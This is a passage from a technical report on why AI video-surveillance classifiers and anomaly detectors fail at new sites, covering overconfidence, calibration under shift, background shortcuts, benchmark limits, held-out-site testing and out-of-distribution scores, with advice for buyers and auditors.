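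Suppose the input for the hug doubles in size and the constants are small enough to ignore. The logits also double, to 0.4, 6.4 and −0.8, and confidence in "fight" rises from 92.8% to 99.7%. Doubling the input again raises confidence above 99.99%, even though the clip doesn't show a fight and the input is now further from every training example.

A camera can't produce unlimited pixel values, because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, so they also ran experiments. They scaled up images of random noise until networks reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. For networks trained on four standard image collections, confidence stayed above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

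A working camera rarely produces random noise, so their tests on real photographs are more relevant to surveillance. One network had learned to sort small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 collection, such as aeroplanes and cats. Its confidence averaged 94.9% on new photographs of those things and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which all ten answers are wrong. Confidence does carry some information about unfamiliarity, since a random photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set had a higher confidence than a random house number about 85% of the time. But someone looking at a single answer with 80% confidence would have little reason to suspect that it was meaningless.

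As a remedy, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes for those images. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the variant that the network classified most confidently, and trained on that. This reduced confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs of other things, stayed at 76.4%.

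A hug is more like those similar photographs than like the house numbers, because it shows the same kind of scene and people as a fight but differs in what the people are doing. The theorem therefore explains confident answers to broken or bizarre inputs better than it explains why a classifier is confident about a hug, and training on noise would probably do little to help with hugs.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported similar evidence from video in *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?*. They trained a network on UCF101, a collection of 101 human actions, and measured how well it separated familiar clips from four sets of unfamiliar ones. The average ROC-AUC was 0.665, which means that when a familiar clip was paired with an unfamiliar one, the network rated the unfamiliar clip as more familiar about one time in three. Adding random noise to the training barely changed the average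 (0.664). Adding real but unusual footage, including film trailers, accidents and stage performances, raised it to 0.750.

Two of the four test sets came from the same collection as the added footage, which may inflate that average. On HMDB51, an independent set of ordinary human actions, the figure rose from 0.639 to 0.694. Varied footage seems to help more than noise, but even the improved network often fails to distinguish unfamiliar actions from familiar ones.

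### Calibration and what happens to it at a new site

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the clips that it labels with about 90% confidence, about 90% should have the correct label. To measure the mismatch, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of clips, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 clips. For 800 of them, the average confidence is 95% and 760 answers (95%) are right. For the other 200, the average confidence is 70% and 130 answers (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, an excellent result. At another station on a wet night, the same software might give the same confidences but get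 only 600 of the 800 and 100 of the 200 right. The ECE would then be 0.20, but the operator's screen would show the same confidences as before.

After training, vendors can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T, before softmax. They choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled clips. With T = 1.5, the network's confidence drops from 92.6% to 81.1% on the fight and from 92.8% to 81.6% on the hug. If the network had been overconfident about fights, its confidence is now closer to its actual accuracy on them. Its confidence on the hug is still wrong, because T was chosen using clips that contained no hugs and is the same for every clip.

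Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well calibration holds up under image distortion, a form of covariate shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two collections of photographs. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the table gives the median ECE across distortions and the ECE that the worst quarter of distortions reached or exceeded, both in percentage points.

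| Method | Median distortion | Worst quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling helped, but the improvement shrank as the distortions got worse. An ensemble, which averages the confidences of several networks, each trained from different random starting weights, did better. The networks are more likely to disagree when an image is unfamiliar, which lowers the average. Most of the benefit came with five networks, but running five takes about five times the computing power at every camera. Making one network larger did not improve its calibration under strong distortion.

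Temperature scaling can even make a model's calibration worse, as it did when Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the data in a set of online adverts to imitate change over time. All these results date from 2019 and none concerns surveillance video, so the percentages won't apply to a platform camera. The reason for the failure still applies, because a vendor who tunes T on last summer's footage has no information about next winter's.

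Under semantic shift, inputs belong to none of the classes a closed-set classifier has learned. The classifier cannot be calibrated on these inputs, because every answer is wrong and any confidence is too high. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to identify ten types of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture of those ten types and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

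Calibration can fail even when every scene is familiar. Suppose the vendor's test set has equal numbers of walks, fights and falls, and the 92.6% confidence is perfectly calibrated there. Fights make up one third of that set but only 20 in 10,000 clips at the station. In the test set, the odds of a fight start at 1 to 2 and rise to 12.5 to 1 at this confidence, a 25-fold increase. At the station, the odds start at 20 to 9,980, and multiplying by 25 gives about 1 to 20. If fights and harmless clips otherwise look the same in both places, an alert showing 93% confidence is right about 5% of the time.

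A buyer who wants to treat the classifier's confidence as a probability needs labelled clips from their own cameras, with each behaviour appearing roughly as often as it does there. The vendor should also say which clips it used for calibration and when they were recorded.

### Recognising the place instead of the action

The hug gets a high logit because it looks like a fight, but a network can also produce a high logit for reasons unrelated to what anyone in the clip is doing. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and the background often does. Tamang and colleagues describe how models pick up such spurious features and miss those causally linked to the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, if a developer's fight clips come from nightclub doorways and the harmless clips from shopping streets, the network can learn to use neon light to predict fighting.

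Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much the background alone gives away. They took a network that other researchers had trained to recognise types of places, such as classrooms and swimming pools, and left its weights unchanged. On top of its output they trained a simple classifier to name the 101 actions in UCF101. It got 59.7% right, compared with 1.0% for guessing. They express the result as a scene bias:

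B = ln(accuracy from scene features / accuracy from guessing) = ln(59.7 / 1.0) = 4.09

A collection in which the place did not help predict the action would score zero. The measure may somewhat overstate the role of the background, because people were still visible in the frames and place recognition can respond to their clothes or equipment.

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) painted a grey box over every person they could detect in Kinetics, a collection of about 300,000 short clips of 400 actions. A network trained on the original clips classified 74.5% of the originals correctly, and still managed 38.7% with the people hidden. A second network, trained only on clips with the people hidden, classified 65.7% of the originals correctly and beat the first network on some actions, including the long jump and basketball. The moving boxes still show where people are and how fast they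 move, but not what their arms are doing.

For the opposite test, they collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as playing an invisible violin. The people include mime artists, party game players and footballers celebrating a goal. They kept only clips whose action a human observer could recognise. The network trained on ordinary Kinetics footage got 8.6% right. It labelled a man playing piano on a cloth-covered table as giving a back massage, and footballers who pretended to bowl as shooting at goal.

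Only part of that collapse is due to the missing background. Mime artists exaggerate, and every method did poorly on their clips. The network also had to choose among 400 labels, some as similar as eating different kinds of food. But its accuracy was only 4.5% on clips where neither the place nor any object gave a clue, which suggests that it had depended heavily on both.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tested models that work from body pose, as many surveillance systems do. The best one, which uses the internal features of a pose estimator, classified 14.2% of the mimes correctly. Models that use explicit stick figures ranged from 5.8% to 12.6%. But on the ordinary Kinetics clips, the best pose model reached only 32.8%, less than half the figure for the network that used the full picture. Using pose to avoid the background shortcut can therefore substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary footage.

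Developers can also train a network to avoid the shortcut. Choi and colleagues added two terms to the usual training loss. One penalises the network if a second network can predict the type of place from its features. The other uses clips with the people painted out and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the actions, since no one is visible. The second network's accuracy at predicting the place fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. When they retrained the debiased network on other datasets, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48, which contains only dives and so has few background clues. The gain was only one percentage point on UCF101, where the background reveals much more about the action. A vendor who evaluates on footage with the same shortcut as the training clips will therefore see little reason to remove it.

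Training larger models on far more varied footage does not appear to have solved the problem. Weinzaepfel and Rogez tested a network that other researchers had first trained on 65 million social-media videos. It classified 11.3% of the mimes correctly, two or three points more than their standard network, but its design was also different, so the extra videos may not explain the whole gain. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) examines newer models, including CLIP and video models that answer questions in words. It still describes action recognition models as often relying on the background, gives the example of a violinist on a baseball field, and notes that few studies had examined this bias in the newer models. A vendor's statement that its product uses a large pretrained model is therefore no evidence that the product ignores the background.

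Unlike in these collections, the background on a fixed camera is the same in every clip. It can't help the network tell a fight from a walk, but it can bias every answer in the same direction. Suppose a passer-by produces logits of 3.0 for "walk", 1.5 for "fight" and 0 for "fall", which gives "fight" a probability of 18%. If the platform's lighting resembles the places where the training fights happened and adds 2 to the "fight" logit, the probability rises to 61%. The operator would see one camera raise alarms all day while a nearby one raises hardly any. Resetting the threshold for that camera might hide the problem until someone replaces the lamps.

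An auditor can repeat the masking test on the vendor's own clips by painting out the people and running the classifier again. Its accuracy should fall to roughly that of guessing, about a third for three equally common classes. If it stays well above that, the classifier is inferring the label from the background or the movement of the boxes. The auditor can also film colleagues walking and hugging in the place where the vendor recorded its fights. A test on another dataset would also reveal the shortcut, but its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of different cameras and people.

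### When the detector treats the unusual as dangerous

If passengers often hug on the platform, an anomaly detector's normal footage includes hugs, so it should give them a low score. Its typical error is to give a high score to something rare but harmless. A man carrying a mattress or a school choir singing on the stairs may be more unusual than a scuffle.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this argument about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research on detecting intruders but so rarely used in practice. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble known examples than things that resemble none. They also noted that normal network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly. Even when a detector correctly reports something unusual, someone still has to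 work out whether it is an attack, since a large file transfer at three in the morning could be a theft or the weekly backup.

A better detector doesn't solve this. Suppose, using invented numbers for the platform, that 200 of the 10,000 clips show something unusual, and that 15 of the 20 fights are among them. A perfect detector of unusual events would flag exactly those 200 clips. Only 7.5% of its alerts would show a fight, and it would miss the five fights that look like ordinary jostling. To do better, the system needs some information about harm, which footage of normal days doesn't contain.

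The table sets out what each design would probably do with four scenes.

| Scene | Classifier with walk, fight and fall | Anomaly detector trained on this platform |
|---|---|---|
| Couple embracing, a daily event | "Fight", high confidence | Low score |
| Passer-by giving chest compressions | "Fight" or "fall", possibly with high confidence | High score |
| Man carrying a mattress | One of the three, confidence unpredictable | High score |
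| Pickpocket working in a crowd | "Walk", high confidence | Low score |

Running both models can therefore help with the embrace, where a confident "fight" label with a low anomaly score gives staff a reason to doubt the alert. It does not help with the pickpocket, whom neither model flags. The two models can also agree and still be wrong, as they may about the passer-by giving chest compressions, although that alert is still useful because it brings someone to look.

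Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for anomaly detection, but they advised developers to keep its task narrow and to be clear about which threat it should find. For cameras, that favours places where hardly anything harmless happens. A person on railway tracks at two in the morning is either in danger or working there, and a maintenance schedule can help distinguish the two. An unusual event is much weaker evidence of danger on a busy concourse, where almost any behaviour can be harmless.

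## Checking the training footage and testing on unseen cameras

A buyer can learn almost nothing from a network's weights, but anyone can watch its training footage. Someone who watches it for an afternoon may find that every fight takes place in daylight, or that nobody pushes a pram. Testing the system at sites that supplied none of the footage then shows how much such gaps matter.

### What the research collections contain

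Many published scores for anomaly detectors come from a few public collections. *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) and *MS2CAST* (2026) describe four from university campuses. The fifth in the table, UCF-Crime, consists of real surveillance videos that Waqas Sultani and colleagues gathered from YouTube and LiveLeak and published in 2018.

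| Collection | Footage | Training and test clips | What counts as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped1 | One walkway | 34 and 36 | Bicycles and other vehicles, people crossing the walkway |
| UCSD Ped2 | One walkway | 16 and 12 | Bicycles, skateboards, vehicles |
| CUHK Avenue | One campus avenue | 16 and 21 | Running, walking the wrong way, hanging around, throwing objects |
| ShanghaiTech | 13 fixed cameras on a campus | 330 and 107 | Running, fighting, riding |
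| UCF-Crime | 128 hours of internet video from many places | 1,610 and 290 | 13 categories, including fighting, robbery, shoplifting and road accidents |

In the campus collections, the training clips show only normal activity. The teams that released the footage also supplied the labels for the test frames. For UCF-Crime, annotators marked each training video only as normal or abnormal. Several people marked when the event in each test video began and ended, and the researchers averaged their times. Song and Lee (2026) note in *Look Inside Each Video* that later re-annotation of UCF-Crime found substantial disagreement between annotators, so even a perfect detector's output would conflict with some annotators' labels.

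A high score on Ped2 means that a model can find a bicycle on a footpath, but none of the dataset's 12 abnormal events is an assault. Avenue counts running as abnormal, although passengers at a station often run to catch trains. Only ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime include fights, and in both a model can earn most of its score on other events. A buyer who wants a fight detector should therefore ask for the score on fights alone and the number of fights used to calculate it.

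Abnormal events are also far more common in these collections than on a real camera. They appear in 82% of the test frames in Ped2, 56% in Ped1 and 24% in Avenue. A system that flagged everything would have a precision of 82% on Ped2, but only 0.2% on the platform in the earlier example, which had 20 fights in 10,000 clips.

### Staged clips and small theft collections

Collections of thefts are often much smaller. Sohaib (2026), in *Clip-Level Suspicious Activity Detection in Retail Surveillance Videos*, trained a detector on the Kipshidze collection, which has 182 clips of 5 to 21 seconds. In 92 of them someone steals from a shop display, usually by hiding goods in a bag or clothing, and in the other 90 people browse. Each clip has one label, "normal" or "shoplifting". The camera looks down from a fixed angle at one main person, and nobody blocks the view.

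The full system reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.94 on 28 test clips. Sohaib also tried a version that used only three numbers per frame: how many people the person detector found, its average confidence, and how much that confidence varied. This version reached 0.83, even though none of the three numbers describes a hand or an object.

Sohaib reads this as evidence that such statistics are not enough on their own. An auditor should also take it as a warning that the three numbers may differ between theft clips and other clips for reasons unrelated to stealing. Bending over to hide something may make a person harder to detect, in which case the numbers carry a little real information about theft. But the theft clips may just show people further from the camera or with more bystanders. An auditor can compare the numbers between the two groups in an hour, without training a model.

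The test contains 14 thefts, so each one the model misses lowers recall by about seven percentage points. Sohaib trained the main model three times and its ROC-AUC varied by only about 0.01, but every run used the same 28 test clips, so the small variation doesn't show how the model would perform on other clips. For one version of the system, Sohaib gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.00.

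Cazáres Leyva, Gachuz Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos*, took more care to vary their footage. Their software is meant to detect snatch thefts, in which someone grabs an item and runs. They staged 29 robberies and 61 harmless interactions, filming them on different days, at different times and places, and from different viewpoints. The software works from stick figures and measures things such as the distance from one person's hand to the other's hip.

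They then tested it on 47 clips from the internet with other people, places and camera angles. The software had found five of the six robberies in the staged validation clips, and it found 10 of the 17 in the internet clips. It also raised a false alarm on five of the 30 harmless internet clips. With so few robberies, the drop in detection could easily be due to chance. Testing on internet clips is still better than only holding out some of the staged clips, because nothing about the staging could help the software on the internet footage.

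### A coverage table for one station

A coverage table sets the conditions at a site beside those in the training footage. Suppose the operator of a suburban station wants a fight detector for its ticket hall and two open platforms. The vendor has trained one on 2,400 clips, 600 of them fights that actors performed in a sports hall and a car park. Staff can fill in the site column after walking round the station and looking at footage from different seasons. The vendor fills in the training column, and someone else checks it against a random sample of the clips.

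| Condition | At the station | In the training clips | Before purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 3 m in the hall, 6 m on the platforms | 2.5 to 4 m | Stage fights under a 6 m camera |
| Light | Daylight, lamps, low sun on platform 1 until 9 a.m. | 2,150 clips in daylight or indoors, 250 under lamps, none in low sun | Test platform 1 in the early morning |
| Weather | Rain on 120 days a year, some fog and snow | 40 clips in rain, all from one evening | Record on several wet days |
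| Crowding | Up to 150 people in view | At most 12 | Keep the detector off at rush hour until it passes a test there |
| Clothing | Winter coats, hoods, long skirts, high-visibility jackets | Sports clothes and light jackets | Repeat the staged fights in winter clothing |
| Equipment | Pushchairs, wheelchairs, crutches, suitcases | Suitcases | Record ordinary use of the others |
| Innocent look-alikes | Hugs, pupils play-fighting, fans dancing, staff helping someone up | Handshakes | Record at least 50 of each |

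The number of clips can mislead, so the table should also give the number of sites and recording days. Forty clips from one wet evening share the same puddles, umbrellas and drops on the lens, so they amount to one example of rain.

The table should count fights and harmless clips separately. If 240 of the 250 clips filmed under lamps show fights, a network that labels every lamplit clip a fight will be right on 96% of them. A combined count would show that the footage covers lamplight, even though the network had learned the background shortcut described in the previous section. The solution is to record harmless behaviour under the same lamps, preferably with the same actors on the same night.

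Conditions also combine, and seven rows with three variants each give 3^7, or 2,187, combinations, which is too many to film. The operator can pick the few that matter most at this station, such as a wet Saturday night in winter, when people wear hoods and fights are most likely. Footage of harmless behaviour is easy to get because the operator can use ordinary recordings from the station's cameras, provided it has a legal basis for doing so.

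The last row of the table can never be complete. In a reported US military test, a person detector failed to detect people who moved in ways absent from its training. Filling in the table can therefore reveal gaps without proving that there are no others. The table also goes out of date. Noghre and colleagues point out that normal behaviour changes over time, for example with the seasons, and that a model that isn't updated may raise false alarms. New lamps or a new school nearby are good reasons to fill in the table again.

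### Holding out whole sites

Vendors usually set aside some clips for testing. If they choose these at random, almost every camera supplies footage to both training and test. For example, if a collection has ten clips per camera and each clip has a one-in-five chance of going into the test, the chance that a test clip's other nine are also in the test is 0.2^9, about one in two million. So the network has almost always trained on that camera's background and lighting, and often on the same actors. Anything it has memorised about them can raise its test score without helping at a new station.

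Sohaib split the 182 theft clips at random. He checked that no clip had frames in both the training and test sets, and he chose the alert threshold without using the test clips. But he did not check whether the same shop, camera or actor appeared in both sets. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the system in other settings.

A better test keeps all the clips from a site together. With five sites, the developer trains on four, chooses the threshold using only those four, and runs the result unchanged on the fifth. The developer repeats this with a fresh network until each site has been left out once. Resetting the threshold on the test site's labelled clips would spoil the test, because a new customer has no such clips on the first day. If an actor performed at two sites, the developer should also drop that actor's clips from the training set whenever either site is the test site.

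Here are invented results for a fight detector, with 20 staged fights and a normal day's footage at each site.

| Site left out | Fights detected | False alarms that day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 20 | 3 |
| B | 16 of 20 | 5 |
| C | 18 of 20 | 2 |
| D | 15 of 20 | 4 |
| E | 6 of 20 | 61 |

On average, the detector finds 72% of fights and raises 15 false alarms, but these averages don't match the results at any of the five sites. If E is the only site with cameras at 6 metres, its result is the best indication of how the detector would perform on the imagined station's platforms. The vendor should therefore report each site's result alongside its conditions.

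Five sites are a small sample, however many clips they supply. Even if the vendor had chosen them at random from its customers and the detector had done well at all five, the true share of sites where it fails could be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. At that failure rate, the chance of five successes in a row would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. Vendors rarely choose test sites at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

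The developer's choice of which footage to leave out of training matters. *LLM Enhanced Action Recognition via Hierarchical Global-Local Skeleton-Language Model* (2026) describes the standard tests for NTU RGB+D, a collection of 56,880 samples of 60 actions by 40 people. One test splits the people into a training group and a test group. Another trains on cameras 2 and 3 and tests on camera 1. Leaving out a camera is stricter than splitting the samples at random, but it doesn't necessarily test the network in a new place. If several cameras film the same performance at once, as in the smaller Northwestern-UCLA collection, leaving one out only tests a new angle on performances the network has already trained on.

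Footage from a new site can still share features with the training footage, such as being staged. In the shoplifting study from the first section, the model did much worse on real thefts than on staged ones from the same store. If actors perform the fights at every site, testing on a site left out of training still measures how well the network recognises acting.

In its Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' software on footage they never receive. It reports results for known facilities, where developers had training footage, separately from results for unknown facilities. Most of the activities are everyday ones, such as opening a vehicle door or putting down an object, so an ActEV score is weak evidence of how well the software detects fights. A buyer can still copy the arrangement by keeping one site's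 footage secret and running the vendor's software on it.

Someone then has to calculate a score from several cameras' footage, and the usual method hides a good deal. Researchers pool the frames of all test videos and compute one ROC-AUC, which compares every abnormal frame with every normal one. Song and Lee separated these comparisons into those within one video and those between two videos:

pooled score = w × score within videos + (1 − w) × score between videos

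Here w is the share of comparisons that fall within one video. In the version of ShanghaiTech for weakly labelled training, w is 0.14%. Raising the score within videos from chance to perfect would therefore add at most 0.07 percentage points to the pooled score.

Song and Lee then trained classifiers that give each whole video a single score, which contains no information about when anything happens. The best one reached a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.972 on ShanghaiTech and 0.814 on UCF-Crime. Song and Lee did not test whether these classifiers had learned to recognise cameras, but a classifier can score well that way if a few cameras supply most of the abnormal videos in both the training and test sets.

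Detectors trained only on normal footage depended less on this effect. When Song and Lee replaced one such detector's scores on ShanghaiTech with the average score for each video, its pooled ROC-AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.619, so it had been finding abnormal moments within videos. A buyer can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a separate score for each camera and the number of false alarms on days when nothing happened.

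### An audit of 64 training and test pairs

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested anomaly detectors on cameras that had supplied none of their normal footage. He used the Ped1, Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech datasets and four widely used image networks: CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Each network turns a whole frame into a list of numbers, called features. Rashidi left the networks' weights unchanged, so a detector learned about a place only from its collection of normal frames.

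The detector scores a test frame by finding the five normal training frames with the most similar features and subtracting their average similarity from one. Combining four training collections, four test collections and four networks gives 64 tests. The training and test frames come from the same collection in 16 tests and from different collections in the other 48.

| Network | Same collection | Different collection |
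|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| Mean | 0.704 | 0.499 |

A mean ROC-AUC of 0.499 is no better than guessing. Scores for individual train-test pairs ranged from 0.340, for CLIP trained on Ped2 and tested on ShanghaiTech, to 0.714, for DINOv2 trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on Ped2.

This is probably because these features describe the whole picture. At a new camera, the paving, trees and viewing angle make every frame differ from the training frames, and one bicycle adds very little to that difference. Changing the alert threshold would not help, because ROC-AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

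Differences in what counts as abnormal may explain part of the drop. Running is abnormal in Avenue, while bicycles and other vehicles are abnormal in Ped1 and Ped2. But Ped1 and Ped2 share a definition, and detectors still averaged only 0.606 when trained on Ped1 and tested on Ped2, and 0.461 in the other direction.

To check whether the scoring rule was at fault, Rashidi tried a second detector on the same features. It summarises the normal frames by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together, and scores a new frame x by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

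D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

On Ped1, Ped2 and Avenue, this detector scored 0.704 when trained and tested on the same collection, but 0.497 when tested on a different one. The original detector fell similarly, from 0.707 to 0.505, so the drop occurs with either of these two scoring rules. Both detectors use the same whole-frame features, so this result isn't evidence about systems that first find the people and then examine how they move.

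Rashidi also concludes that the network with the best features transfers worst, because DINOv2 scored highest on the same collection and dropped most on new ones. This is weak evidence, since all four networks scored within about 0.01 of guessing on new collections, so whichever started highest was almost certain to drop most.

His results hint that varied training footage helps. ShanghaiTech has 13 cameras, and the other collections have one each. When scores are averaged over the four networks, detectors trained on ShanghaiTech reached 0.560 on Ped1 and 0.539 on Avenue, higher than detectors trained on any other foreign collection. For Ped2, the best source was Ped1, the other walkway from the same university. These are small improvements on scores close to chance.

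At a threshold that catches 90% of abnormal frames, Rashidi reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour. He counts every wrongly flagged frame as an alarm and assumes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector flags about 89% of normal frames. A real system would merge consecutive flagged frames into one alert, so a guard might receive a few very long alerts instead of nine every second, but they would be no more useful. A detector that flagged frames at random would do about as well, since it would have to flag 90% of normal frames to catch 90% of abnormal ones. Even when the training and test footage came from the same collection, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, or 73% of normal frames.

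Rashidi's audit is a single-author preprint that tests a deliberately simple detector. The detector processes single frames, so it cannot measure speed or direction. Its ROC-AUC on ShanghaiTech is about 0.69, well below the 0.845 that *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) reports for a recent method. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Rashidi used a redistributed version of ShanghaiTech with 71,030 test frames, whereas *MS2CAST* lists 42,883. His confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because he treats frames as independent although neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical.

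Rashidi argues that surveillance always involves new cameras, which would make the low score the relevant one. That is true on the day of installation, but an anomaly detector of this kind needs only normal footage to train on, and an operator can collect a week of it before switching on the alerts. The audit is strong evidence against skipping that step when the detector uses whole-frame features, but it doesn't show how well a better detector would do at a new camera.

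### Methods built to transfer between scenes

A detector that works from stick figures receives no background, so it should have less trouble with a new place. Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VQ-VAD* with a network that learns 1,024 short patterns of normal movement during training. The network represents a new pose sequence with the closest patterns, then reconstructs the sequence from them. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. If several people are in view, the frame gets the highest of their scores.

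They trained one version on CMU Panoptic, a set of recordings of people moving in a studio full of cameras, and tested it on surveillance footage without adjustment. They also trained a version on ShanghaiTech and tested it on other datasets, alongside an older pose method, STG-NF. NWPU Campus has 43 cameras and HuVAD has seven.

| Method and training footage | ShanghaiTech | NWPU Campus | HuVAD |
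|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAD, same collection | 0.806 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| VQ-VAD, CMU Panoptic | 0.751 | 0.615 | 0.574 |
| VQ-VAD, ShanghaiTech | – | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| STG-NF, same collection | 0.859 | 0.626 | 0.576 |
| STG-NF, ShanghaiTech | – | 0.624 | 0.543 |

All of these scores beat guessing, and the transfer from the studio to ShanghaiTech is impressive, with a drop of only about 0.05. Rashvand and colleagues also describe the scores on NWPU Campus and HuVAD as strong generalisation. But a ROC-AUC of 0.6 means the detector wrongly ranks two in five pairs of one normal and one abnormal example. Another method, trained on HuVAD itself, reached 0.761 there, so local footage can help a lot.

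On NWPU Campus, by contrast, training on the dataset's own footage made almost no difference to either method, which suggests that unfamiliar cameras are not the main obstacle. *Autoregressive Denoising Score Matching is a Good Video Anomaly Detector* (2025) explains that the dataset includes behaviour that is abnormal in one place and normal in another, which is a likelier obstacle. A stick figure on a bicycle, for example, may look the same on a road as on a footpath. A pose method avoids one cause of failure by discarding the background, but it also loses the information it needs to judge such cases.

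The 2025 method does the opposite and gives the network a label for the scene it is analysing. This can help when the same camera appears in training, but a newly installed camera has no learned label. *Beyond Isolated Entities* tests on a hand-picked part of NWPU Campus, with a focus on behaviour that is abnormal anywhere, such as climbing, stealing or fighting. This is a reasonable choice for a fight detector, but a vendor who quotes such a score should say which part of the dataset it covers.

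*STEP* (2026), another pose method, scored 0.772 on ShanghaiTech after training on UBnormal, which is entirely computer-animated, and 0.863 after training on ShanghaiTech itself. The paper attributes the difference to the narrow range of animated movements, which leads the model to treat harmless real movements as strange. Training on both collections gave 0.860, so adding animation to the real footage made little difference.

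Transfer is much worse for detectors that learn from weakly labelled videos. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.561 when training on ShanghaiTech and testing on UCF-Crime, and 0.559 in the other direction. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, though the paper presents them as evidence of robustness because they beat those of every method it compared them with. Performance may drop less between two railway stations than in this test, because ShanghaiTech's campus footage is very different from UCF-Crime's crime videos and the two datasets define abnormal events differently.

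No single transfer score can predict how well a model will work at a new station. A buyer can measure this by testing the vendor's model at a held-out camera twice, once as delivered and once after training on a week of that camera's normal footage. Both tests should use the same later recordings, including some staged fights. A large improvement means that every new camera will need its own footage before anyone relies on its alerts. If both scores are high, the vendor can install the model as it is. If both are low, as on NWPU Campus, more footage of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the buyer should check again whether the camera shows the behaviour at all.

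## Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is to the system

No test before purchase can cover everything a camera will film over the next five years. A classifier therefore needs a second output, beside its label, to warn staff when a live clip is unlike its training clips. An OOD score serves this purpose, with a higher score meaning that the clip is less familiar to the model. Some papers reverse the sign so that familiar clips score higher, but this doesn't change how clips rank by familiarity.

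The OOD score is a check on the classifier's label and doesn't raise an alert by itself, as an anomaly detector's score does. A clip labelled "fight" with a high OOD score may not show a fight, because the classifier had little relevant footage to learn from.

### Setting the threshold

The usual rule sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar clips pass. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 clips of walking, fighting and falling from the operator's own cameras, none of them used in training. The vendor computes each clip's OOD score, sorts the scores and takes the 950th-lowest as the threshold. The system then treats any live clip with a higher score as unfamiliar.

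This rule produces unnecessary warnings however good the score is. Suppose 9,800 of a day's 10,000 clips are familiar and 200 show behaviour that appears in no training clip. The system will flag about 490 familiar clips, because the rule lets only 95% of them pass.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar clips that also pass at this threshold. If it is 50%, the system flags 100 of the 200 unfamiliar clips along with the 490 familiar ones, so about five in six flagged clips are familiar. FPR stands for "false-positive rate", which can mislead a buyer because "positive" here means familiar. A false positive is an unfamiliar clip that passes, so a high FPR95 means missed warnings rather than false alarms.

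In OOD detection, AUROC (also called ROC-AUC) is the probability that a random unfamiliar clip has a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. Because AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR95 uses only one, one OOD score can do better than another on AUROC but worse on FPR95.

The 95% rule can also fail badly for rare behaviours. Only 20 of the platform's 10,000 clips show a fight. The system could flag all 20 as unfamiliar and still let 95% of familiar clips pass. To prevent this, the vendor can use known fights to set a separate threshold for clips that the classifier labels "fight".

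### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest OOD score is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

U = 1 − max p

Li and colleagues trace the field of OOD detection to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who used this probability as their baseline. The score fails on the fight and the hug from the earlier section because U is 7.4% for the fight and 7.2% for the hug, which makes the hug look slightly more familiar.

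*Energy*, the score that *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced, uses the overall size of the logits z, which softmax discards:

E = −ln (e^(z_walk) + e^(z_fight) + e^(z_fall))

The sum in brackets was 58.97 for the fight and 26.42 for the hug. Their logarithms are 4.08 and 3.27, so the energies are −4.08 and −3.27. The hug has the higher energy, so it counts as less familiar, although the system's confidence is almost the same for both.

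Rearranging the formula shows why. The logarithm of the sum equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the largest confidence, which for the hug is 3.2 + 0.07. When a classifier is confident, the second term is close to zero, so energy mostly measures the size of the largest logit.

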